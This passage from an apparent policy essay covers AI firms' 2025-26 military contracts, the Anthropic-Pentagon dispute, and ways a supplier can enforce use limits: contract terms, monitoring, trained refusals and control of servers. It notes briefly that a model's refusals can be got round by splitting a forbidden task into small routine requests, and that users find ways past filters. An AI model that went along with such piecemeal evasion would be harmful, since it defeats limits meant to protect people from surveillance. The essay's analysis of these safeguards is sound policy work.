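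Google kept the promises about weapons and surveillance on its website until February 2025, when it published new principles without them in a post co-written by Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 on the understanding that the military would not use its technology. Asked about this later, Hassabis said that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted. He also said that Google's principles had not changed, and that they had always required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh its harms.

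The defence of democracies is a serious argument for changing the policy, but Hassabis's claim that nothing had changed is hard to accept. A company that replaces a promise not to build weapons with a promise to weigh benefits against harms can then decide to build them.

Google was one of the four developers that signed Pentagon contracts in 2025. In late April 2026 it agreed to let the Department use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal. Management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the military and planned to continue, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

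Nolan's article gives several reasons why the staff had less power than in 2018. Layoffs and cost-cutting had made jobs less secure. After Maven, according to Laura Nolan, the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. Google could also say that refusing carried legal and business risks; the Department had just designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

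The two cases also differ in what Google stood to lose by refusing, which had little to do with the strength of the staff. In 2018, it gave up a small contract for a particular job, whereas refusing in 2026 would have kept its main AI product off classified networks that its closest rivals were on. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues were unaware of the deal because Google had never clearly announced it.

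Google has still turned down some weapons work. In February 2026 it withdrew from the Pentagon's $100 million contest for drone-swarm software after its proposal had advanced. Bloomberg reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review, although Google officially cited a lack of resources.

### Recruiting senior colleagues

Alex Turner, the DeepMind research scientist who opposed the classified deal from within the company, thought Google could withstand losing a hundred ordinary engineers but not a few hard-to-replace stars. He focused on Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project. In 2018 Dean, Hassabis and more than 5,000 others had signed a pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development of lethal autonomous weapons.

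Turner gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean, and several senior employees signalled that they would back him. During his holidays he also wrote 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules that Google could offer the Pentagon instead, a detail that protest letters usually omit. Under his proposal, a human would have to control each use of force, and the military could not use Google's AI to profile people in bulk. Defensive systems against incoming missiles would be allowed. A review body of seven senior staff would advise on defence contracts, and Google's AI employees would be told in a yearly report if executives had overruled it.

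He took the proposal to a lunch with Dean in California on 17 March. Dean didn't take up the suggestion that he lead the review body. In April, Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to members of their teams, who said an answer would take months. Google signed before they answered, and Turner learned of it late at night from a group chat.

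Turner also looked for help outside Google. At a conference in Paris in February, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned for years against autonomous weapons, suggested that the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI would poll its members on whether to support Anthropic. Russell said on stage that the poll depended on having enough time. Turner paid $75 to join so that he could vote, but the poll never took place.

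Turner had one partial success. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, as did other Google researchers, nearly half of whom Turner had recruited. The *New York Times* reported that the signatures made some officials warier of Google, because they remembered Maven and worried that the company might pull out again. Google's exit in 2018 had therefore left it some bargaining power eight years later, or at least a reputation that the Pentagon had to take into account, but it doesn't seem to have used either to get binding limits.

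This account comes from one participant, Turner, who warns that readers can't check his descriptions of private conversations. His harshest inference is that Dean never threatened to resign, because he thinks such a threat would have secured at least some binding limits in the contract. He may be right, but Dean could have made a threat that failed, and he may have argued against the deal in private. Turner added in August that Dean had left Google to found a start-up, and that nothing public linked his departure to the Pentagon.

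Hassabis has defended staying. He once tried to negotiate a separate legal structure that would protect DeepMind's independence, and Google refused. He then decided to build trust with Google's leaders so that he would be "at the table" when a safety question came up. Turner replies that Hassabis was at the table for the classified deal, which contained no binding concession to the employees who objected. Hirschman made a similar point about the Vietnam officials. The drone contest gives Hassabis some support, since an internal review seems to have worked there without anyone resigning. But that review considered a specific weapon, whereas the classified agreement covers uses that Google may never learn about.

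### Letters, resignations and a union

Most of the staff who objected in 2026 did so by signing letters. Nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed one called "We Will Not Be Divided", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They accused the Department of War of playing the companies off against each other, a tactic they said would work only if "none of us know where the others stand". They asked their employers to resist demands for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

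The April letter to Pichai went further and asked Google to reject all classified work, because the signatories saw no other way to guarantee that its AI wouldn't contribute to serious harm. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported that more than 20 directors and vice presidents signed it openly. Turner thought the letter drew the line in the wrong place, but he signed it because he preferred a bad limit to none.

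When OpenAI announced a classified agreement, staff protested, some customers boycotted the company, and at least one senior employee, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the deal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Lawyers who compared the published terms thought OpenAI's contract gave firmer guarantees against domestic surveillance than Google's, although the comparison was imperfect because OpenAI had published only part of its contract. OpenAI's employees also had support from customers, which Google's employees mostly lacked.

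Few people resigned from Google over the classified agreement in its first weeks. When Turner wrote his account, he knew of only one other person who had, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android. More people resigned later. In October, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), the BBC found that several staff had left DeepMind or were about to.

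Sofia Liguori's resignation that month changed something at Google, but not its military contracts. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she came to think of this work as "building the nice face of the devil". Her concerns began with Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to Israel. Google says that Nimbus isn't aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work. Biddle reports that Liguori stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, using sick leave and holiday.

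When she left, Liguori published the part of her contract that barred her from criticising DeepMind for the rest of her life. The company then agreed to revise such clauses for former staff. If it does, future objectors will be able to criticise it more openly when they leave, which Hirschman would have counted as a gain. But Liguori had also campaigned for a union at DeepMind, and she lost her vote when she resigned.

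That campaign became public in May 2026. Members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek union recognition (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Google pointed out that DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted. The organisers wanted Google to stop supplying the American and Israeli militaries, restore the promise it dropped in 2025 and set up an independent ethics body. They also wanted each employee to have the right to refuse a project on moral grounds.

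Google declined to recognise the unions and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service, as Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* reported. The talks failed. On 12 November two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). By 1 December the organisers were preparing for a vote among about 1,200 London staff.

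Even if DeepMind employees win their vote for a union, they may not gain the right to refuse military work. According to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), the company argues that a union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holidays. It is probably right about the law, since a British employer compelled to recognise a union has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays unless it agrees to more. The organisers' power comes instead from how hard it is for DeepMind to replace its researchers, and a recognised union could call a strike more easily.

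A right to refuse would resemble the compromise many hospitals have reached with doctors who object to abortion. It would suit a project like Maven, where a manager could move an objector to another team and find a volunteer. It would work less well for Gemini, because an engineer who improves the model's reasoning improves it for every customer, including the military. One DeepMind researcher made this point to Nolan and worried that improvements he had pushed for might now help to hurt people. A right to refuse would let such an engineer decline specific jobs, such as adjusting the safety filters for the Department, but it wouldn't keep the military from using their general improvements to the model.

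### How many engineers object

In the spring of 2020, Aiken and colleagues tried to find out what people who hadn't signed the letters thought by emailing a survey to about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies. Of the 140 who answered the main question, 38% felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Department of Defense, nearly 40% were neutral and under a quarter were negative. The most common attractions were interesting research and the chance to do good. Those who disliked the idea worried most about how the military would use the technology. Respondents were more willing to work on humanitarian projects than on battlefield ones, and many were happier if the money paid only for basic research.

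Only 4% of those invited replied, and people with strong views may have been more or less likely to reply than others. The response rate was the same when the invitation did not mention national security, which is weak evidence against such a bias. Respondents who had worked for defence contractors were more positive than the rest. Experience may have reassured them, but people who object to defence work also tend to avoid defence contractors. The survey predates ChatGPT, the war in Iran and the dispute with Anthropic, so the proportions may have changed.

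Executives seem less troubled by military work than the letters suggest. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed decision-makers at AI companies and interviewed some of them. He concluded that they found the Pentagon an attractive customer, and that its slow, rigid contracting rules were among the biggest obstacles to working with it. Bowne wrote the thesis while working at an Air Force AI programme, and wanted to find out how the Pentagon could attract more firms. Even so, his finding fits later events, since the largest developers signed up once the Department offered flexible contracts and large sums.

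Students starting their careers are divided too. For *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Among the 90 who were in their final year or had just graduated, 48% had no concern about the military using their work, and 30% were concerned or strongly concerned. Men were almost twice as likely as other respondents to be unconcerned. Respondents ranked pay first and ethics last among six factors that might matter in a job.

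Some respondents had applied to a company whose conduct worried them. The researchers gave them examples of that conduct and asked whether they would reconsider. Only 55% said they would now be less likely to apply. Many of the others needed the work or wanted the prestige, and some argued that the company would hire somebody else anyway. The sample is small and consists of volunteers, so the percentages are rough.

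The respondents also underestimated how many of their peers shared their concerns. They guessed that 17% of people in their field were concerned about military use, but 30% of the respondents were. If working engineers make the same mistake, many who would object may keep quiet because they expect to be alone. A letter with several hundred names can correct that mistake however the company responds, which may be why organisers at Google kept writing letters after the first ones failed.

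## Supplying with limits: how the limits are written and enforced

The employees who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" wanted Google and OpenAI to insist on the two limits already in Anthropic's terms. Supplying with limits works only if the supplier can enforce them. Anthropic had strict rules but almost no means of enforcing them, while OpenAI accepted looser wording and kept more control over its software.

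### The dispute over Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War had its own versions, called Claude Gov, which it used through other companies' platforms. The best record of how the relationship broke down is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued in August in one of Anthropic's lawsuits. Neither side disputed most of the facts in it, although many come from sworn statements by Anthropic staff.

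Anthropic allowed the Department more than it allowed ordinary customers. By January 2026 its terms let agencies analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. The terms had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. For a long time the Department didn't treat these two bans as a security problem. While the bans were in force, its counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret clearance.

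The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Department, remembers the earlier terms as much more intrusive. In a podcast interview quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026), he says he found "25 pages of restrictions", including bans on using the model to manage a battle or defend against a missile attack. His account and the judge's may both be right, since he was describing the contracts he inherited and she what Anthropic would accept later.

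The worst argument of the negotiations was also about missiles. At a meeting in early December, Michael asked what would happen if the military needed Claude to help stop a hypersonic missile with two minutes left. By his account, Anthropic's answer was "call me". Anthropic denies this. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that the answer outraged Michael.

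Michael gave a less dramatic account in a sworn statement, saying the Department would have had to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage rules. Even in Michael's account, the company was offering to relax a rule, but the offer was poor because nobody can negotiate an exception in two minutes. A better contract would have included the exception from the start, as Alex Turner did for missile defence in the terms he drafted for Google.

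Michael and Amodei then spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses. On 15 January Amodei wrote that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail and that he was not second-guessing the Department's expertise in running operations. One of his worries about surveillance was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Michael replied that the limits were "just not workable", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He also rejected any distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". Michael owned shares in xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals, which makes his part in the dispute look worse, though it doesn't show that he negotiated in bad faith.

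By then the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had ordered the Department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the Department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

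Amodei told Michael that the Department's last draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines", and that a promise to act lawfully was not enough because American law permits some domestic surveillance. On 26 February he publicly refused the draft. According to Fortune, he said the new wording had made "virtually no progress" on either limit. During the negotiations he had repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. The Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk anyway, and the two sides are still in court over the designation.

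OpenAI, which was negotiating with the Department at the same time, says officials regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it. If so, the two sides were arguing mainly about who would decide whether a use was allowed, and less about what the military would do. Anthropic's bans would have applied even if the Department's lawyers approved a programme, whereas under an "any lawful use" clause their approval would normally have been enough.

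### Five ways to enforce a limit

A supplier can hold a customer to its limits in five main ways, and can combine them. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Means | What the supplier can see | What the supplier can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | Only what the customer or somebody else reveals | Nothing directly |
| Right to terminate | Only what the customer or somebody else reveals | Later use, if it can take the product back |
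| Monitoring | Requests, or at least patterns of use | Nothing by itself, but it can act sooner |
| Training the model to decline | Nothing | Requests that the model recognises as forbidden |
| Control of the servers | As much as the contract lets it look at | Any use, immediately |

Anthropic had little more than the contract clause to enforce its limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's usage policy for the Department was "a purely contractual limit". Once Anthropic had delivered a model to the Department or a contractor, it couldn't read the Department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It could offer a new version, but the Department would test it before deciding whether to install it.

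This helped Anthropic in court. The Department had justified the designation partly by warning that the company might disable Claude during a military operation, but the Department's lawyers could not show how Anthropic would do so. But it also meant that Anthropic, like the drug makers, had to rely on its customer's honesty. The Intercept reported that when Amodei was asked whether his company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know.

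A supplier with a right to terminate can threaten to end the contract, though usually only late. This right is weaker than it sounds. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, explains that a supplier in a dispute under an ordinary federal contract must normally keep working and claim money later. Many of the AI deals appear to be "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the usual procurement rules, so the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. If a supplier's model reaches the military through another company, as Claude did through Palantir, some of the relevant terms may be in a contract between the two companies.

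Termination is also a blunt remedy, because a developer that discovers one forbidden use must either tolerate it or withdraw a tool that many others are using properly. The developer may not even be able to withdraw it. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

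Monitoring can let a supplier detect a breach early enough to act on it. In the commercial version of Claude, safeguards check for harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's safeguards were much weaker. They gave each prompt a risk score but couldn't block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores, so it couldn't use them to monitor the customer.

A supplier might instead send security-cleared staff to watch how the military uses its model. They could check only a small sample, since the Department has more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees. They might also misread what they found, because a request to map someone's movements looks much the same whether the person is a foreign agent or an American journalist.

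Refusals trained into a model go with it, even onto a network that the supplier can't see. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had built its two restrictions into Claude as well as its contracts. The judge found that Anthropic could not enforce its policy by technical means, which suggests that these safeguards did not guarantee compliance.

A model trained to refuse can also turn away people with good reasons for asking. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government and its partners to fix the problem. Failing to refuse a prohibited request is probably more worrying for a use limit. A model can refuse only what it recognises, and an analyst could build a file on an American citizen through a series of small requests that each look like routine office work.

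The customer may also want refusals removed, as the Department's request to OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" suggests. Both sides say this wording was only in a draft, but The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed the document as the signed contract. The lawyer withdrew that confirmation a few hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI. The contract OpenAI signed on 27 February has a section with the same heading, on testing and refining models for national security, but the government blacked out all the text under it.

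A supplier is best able to enforce its limits when it runs the model on servers it controls. It can then filter requests, update the filters when users find a way round them, close accounts, and keep copies of the model off drones and other equipment in the field. Putting the model in the cloud isn't enough, since cloud companies hosted Claude for the Department and Anthropic still had no control over it.

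Stronger means of enforcement are harder for a military to accept. Michael's main complaint against Anthropic was that a supplier might turn off or alter a system while soldiers were relying on it. He was wrong about Anthropic's powers, but the fear would be reasonable if a supplier did control the servers. A contract could reduce the danger by letting the supplier block particular requests but requiring it to give notice before withdrawing the whole service.

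### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI negotiated its agreement in a few days and announced it hours after the Department broke with Anthropic. It said that other developers had removed safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. If the judge is right, that fairly describes Anthropic's position. OpenAI said it would do better by running the model in the cloud with its own "safety stack", the filters and checks around a model. These include classifiers, programs that flag forbidden requests. Cleared OpenAI staff would help the Department use the model and would be "in the loop".

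But the contract permits "all lawful purposes", and most of the limits that follow repeat rules the Department already had. The table compares OpenAI's three red lines with the wording it published.

| Red line | What the published wording forbids | Does it go beyond existing rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Directing them independently where law or Department policy already requires human control | No |
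| High-stakes automated decisions | Taking decisions that already need a human's approval | No |
| Mass domestic surveillance, original wording | "Unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, read in line with existing law | Hardly |
| Mass domestic surveillance, after 2 March | Intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Yes, on purchased data |

The weapons clause is the weakest of these. It applies only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The policy it cites, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and careful testing, but does not ban autonomous weapons. If the Department decides that a weapon needs no human control, the clause doesn't apply to it.

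OpenAI relies more on keeping its models on its servers. It says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon, which the contract doesn't allow. That restriction is an obstacle for a drone that has to keep flying when an enemy jams its radio. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them to a drone with a working link, and OpenAI would have only its filters and staff to detect this.

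OpenAI also says that later changes in the law can't weaken the limits, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". Among the policies in the published clauses, only Directive 3000.09 has a date. The requirement for human control refers to "Department policy" in general, and the Department can rewrite its own policy. An unpublished clause may fix the meaning, but outsiders can't check.

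The surveillance terms improved after a public backlash. On 2 March, three days after the announcement, OpenAI said the Department had accepted a ban on "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with data bought from commercial brokers. Amodei had worried about this use of bought data, so the ban is a real concession. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data and searched it without warrants, with its lawyers' approval. OpenAI's head of national security told a member of the public who asked about this kind of data that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse it at scale. A declassified government report from 2022 shows that the Pentagon was already doing so.

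Critics have focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". American intelligence agencies have long argued that they may lawfully pick up Americans' messages while spying on foreigners, which they call incidental collection. In 2013 a senator asked James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected data on millions of Americans. He replied, "No, sir," and then "Not wittingly". Documents that Edward Snowden leaked soon showed that it did. Tillipman thinks the word "intentionally" could defeat the whole prohibition unless the contract also covers information about Americans that turns up during other work.

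OpenAI added that the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement, but none of the clauses it published contains this promise. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubts that it is in the contract, because such a clause would keep OpenAI's models out of much of the intelligence work on Iran. Carson runs a political group that receives money from Anthropic, so he isn't neutral. OpenAI could answer him by publishing the clause.

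OpenAI wrote that it didn't expect the government to break the agreement, but that if this happened, "as with any contract, we could terminate it". Termination would have come too late for Anthropic. The safety stack is more promising, because a filter can stop a forbidden request before anyone acts on the answer.

The contract permits use for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI controls its safety stack, and Tillipman sees an unresolved conflict if the filters block something lawful. Hegseth's order in January told the Department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which suggests he would want the permission to prevail. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped that good models would keep the government working with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". If the filters depend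 on that, they will last only as long as the Department has no equally good model without them.

In a memo that leaked in March, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". This is too harsh, since OpenAI kept at least some technical control and Anthropic had almost none. The contract papers released so far include a section on system oversight for OpenAI but nothing similar for Google or xAI, though the government has yet to release those companies' classified agreements. But OpenAI's wording is much weaker than Anthropic's. Neither company got the strongest arrangement, which would have combined Anthropic's flat bans with OpenAI's control of the software.

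### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some of the services it sold to Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic spying agency. This is the clearest case so far of a large technology company enforcing a use limit against a military.

In August 2025 the Guardian, working with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, revealed the breach. It reported that the unit had been using a separate area of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Intelligence sources told the reporters that the recordings had helped the army prepare airstrikes. Microsoft forbids customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

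Three months before the Guardian's report, Microsoft had announced that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its products to harm people in Gaza. After the report, it hired outside lawyers to look again. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story, including the military's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled the accounts concerned. Employees had been protesting for months, and some had occupied Smith's office in August.

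Smith said the review had used Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts and emails, and had not looked at the customer's data, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources knew things that Microsoft could not find out for itself. Microsoft ran the servers and could turn off the service at any time, but it didn't know it had a reason to. With better monitoring, it could have found out sooner, but customers would have had to accept a supplier that looks at their files.

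The cut-off probably did little to end the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft took less risk than Anthropic did, since a foreign army can't designate an American company a supply chain risk in the United States. Still, Microsoft was able to end one use while keeping its other contracts with the Israeli military, including for cybersecurity. That is hard to do with a single general-purpose model.

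### Objections to limits of this kind

Critics of both companies complain that the limits are vague. Carson doubts that the Pentagon would consider it surveillance for a language model to assemble files on citizens from government and commercial databases. Military officers dislike the vagueness because they have to plan around it. CDR Salamander, a retired US Navy officer who blogs under that name, compares Anthropic's terms to the "national caveats" he dealt with in Afghanistan, where some allied governments did not let their troops leave the base.

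More careful drafting would answer part of this. Diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons at the United Nations already have a working definition, covering systems that identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". A contract could adopt it and list exceptions, such as missile defence. The comparison with Afghanistan also weakens the officers' case a little, because NATO's commanders put up with the caveats rather than go without the limited help.

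Even a clear limit may be impossible to check. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI could clarify its position only by releasing the contract. The published contract would still show only what the Department had promised, not what it did on a classified network. A former Pentagon official wondered whether a one-star general could report a breach without the Secretary moving him to another post.

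People with clearances may be able to check whether a limit is being followed when the public can't. Congressional committees and the Pentagon's inspector general could compare the contract with the logs, if the contract required the Department to keep them. A limit that nobody checks may still have some effect, because it gives an officer or engineer who sees a breach something definite to report. Microsoft's rule against mass surveillance, for example, gave the Guardian's reporters a standard to compare with what their sources told them.

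Five academics in law, politics and engineering complain, more basically, that Anthropic's limits are too weak. *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, by Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, calls them "quite minimal" because they don't cover foreigners or AI systems that recommend targets for a human to approve. Their second article, *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?*, argues that the dispute has set the ethical bar "problematically low". A decade of research suggests that people who work alongside a machine that appears to have more authority become less able and less willing to exercise moral judgement. This supports Asaro's worry about officers who approve a machine's list of targets. The five would keep language models out of targeting altogether for the foreseeable future.

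The Department rejected even Anthropic's two modest limits, which makes it hard to argue that keeping them modest justified leaving out a ban on using Claude to propose targets. Defenders of Anthropic could say that a supplier has to start with limits its customer might accept. The Department reportedly used Claude to propose targets in Iran, so a ban on that work would probably have ended the relationship earlier.

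Dorsey and colleagues also argue that a company's rules can't replace a government's legal duties. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful before using them. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own rules. Dorsey and colleagues accept that a company's safeguards can be a useful extra precaution, as long as nobody mistakes them for a legal review.

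Tillipman objects to what she calls "regulation by contract", in which a supplier and the military set the rules between themselves. Unlike a law, which is debated in public and applies to everyone until legislators change it, a contract binds only the two parties, who can rewrite it in private. OpenAI and the Department changed their terms on domestic surveillance within days, in response to employees, customers and critics, and the public learned about it from Altman's posts on X. The next supplier's contract might have no such terms. Tillipman thinks Congress and the courts should decide how the military may use AI for surveillance and lethal force, because procurement rules were never meant to settle such questions.

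She is right that a contract is a poor substitute for a law. But existing laws still apply to the government whatever a contract says, and a developer that drops its limits doesn't bring a new law any closer. A stronger objection is that private deals could make legislators feel that somebody else has dealt with the problem. So far the deals seem at least as likely to draw legislators' attention, since the classified contracts prompted Senator Warren's questions to the Department about its safeguards.

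## Supplying without limits: the "any lawful use" rule

Tillipman wants legislators to decide how the military may use AI, rather than leaving it to contracts. An "any lawful use" clause seems to respect this because it adds no limits beyond the law. But it lets the Department decide on uses the law doesn't address, including much of what Anthropic wanted to forbid.

The rule dates from 9 January 2026, when the Department of War (2026) adopted a new AI strategy in a memorandum from Hegseth. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he gave the official in charge of procurement 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Most of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect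 alignment", that is, of models not doing what their users intend.

OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed by mid-February to lift their ordinary guardrails for the Pentagon's unclassified work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The agreements for classified networks followed.

| Supplier | Date in 2026 | Permitted use | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
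| xAI | February | "All lawful" use | None published |
| OpenAI | 27 February | "All lawful purposes" | Three red lines and control of its own filters |
| Google | Late April | "Any lawful government purpose" | A statement of intent, with no veto |
| NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | 1 May | "Lawful operational use" | Terms unpublished |

The Jerusalem Post summarised Google's leaked terms. Under the contract, the system "should not" carry out mass surveillance of Americans or run autonomous weapons unless people properly oversee and control it. Google has no right to veto lawful operations. "Should not" is weak contract language, and even a binding version would allow both uses under human oversight. Google must also adjust its safety filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls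 on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

In June President Trump went further with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that soldiers depend on. Agencies must drop suppliers that repeatedly act against this policy, though waivers of up to a year are allowed. Read literally, the policy would forbid the control that OpenAI says it kept, because a filter that blocks a request prevents a use of the system.

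### What the law says about autonomous weapons

No treaty or American statute bans autonomous weapons as such. The laws of war apply to them as to any other weapon, so an attack aimed at civilians is illegal whether a person or a program picked the target. The more specific rules are in the Department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that nobody has to approve each strike. A commander can study the area, decide to launch the weapon and leave it to find its own targets. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy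 secretary can waive nearly all of the review requirements when the military need is urgent. A weapon that Anthropic's limit would forbid could therefore be lawful and comply with Department policy.

"Appropriate" has no agreed meaning. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, since the right amount of judgement depends on the situation. That flexibility is reasonable, because a battery shooting down missiles needs less supervision than a drone hunting people, but it gives a supplier almost no standard to hold its customer to.

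The definitions are also vague in some cases. A "semi-autonomous" weapon may attack a specific group of targets that an operator has chosen. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm after a particular tank formation, which has scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander chose.

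The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and any autonomous system that isn't a weapon. A language model that only ranks targets for an officer probably belongs in the second group. The Department reportedly used Claude in Iran in a way closer to this than to anything the directive describes.

The Department can also rewrite the directive. Congress only requires it to notify the defence committees within 30 days and explain why. Trump's June memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week later, worried that a rushed revision would cut testing and weaken commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

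The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed writing "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. That would make the phrase harder to delete but no clearer. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a "five-second rule" to guarantee a human operator a few seconds to think before a strike. Five seconds is not long to decide whether to kill somebody, but a court or an inspector could at least check compliance with the rule.

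### A lawful search of bought data

The law on surveillance is stricter. An agency that wants to intercept an American's calls for intelligence purposes normally needs a court order. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company.

But agencies can also buy location data. Many phone apps collect users' locations, which brokers resell. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for data on the open market. The Department's intelligence rules likewise treat information as publicly available if the public can buy it.

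Here is an invented example. Counterintelligence officers suspect that foreign agents are watching a naval base near a large American city. They buy three months of location data on 2 million phones, each recorded about 100 times a day, which makes 18 billion records. They then give a language model three jobs:

1. Find every phone that stopped near the base fence on at least three days. There are 4,000.
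2. Work out where each phone spends the night, and use property and marketing records to put a name to it.
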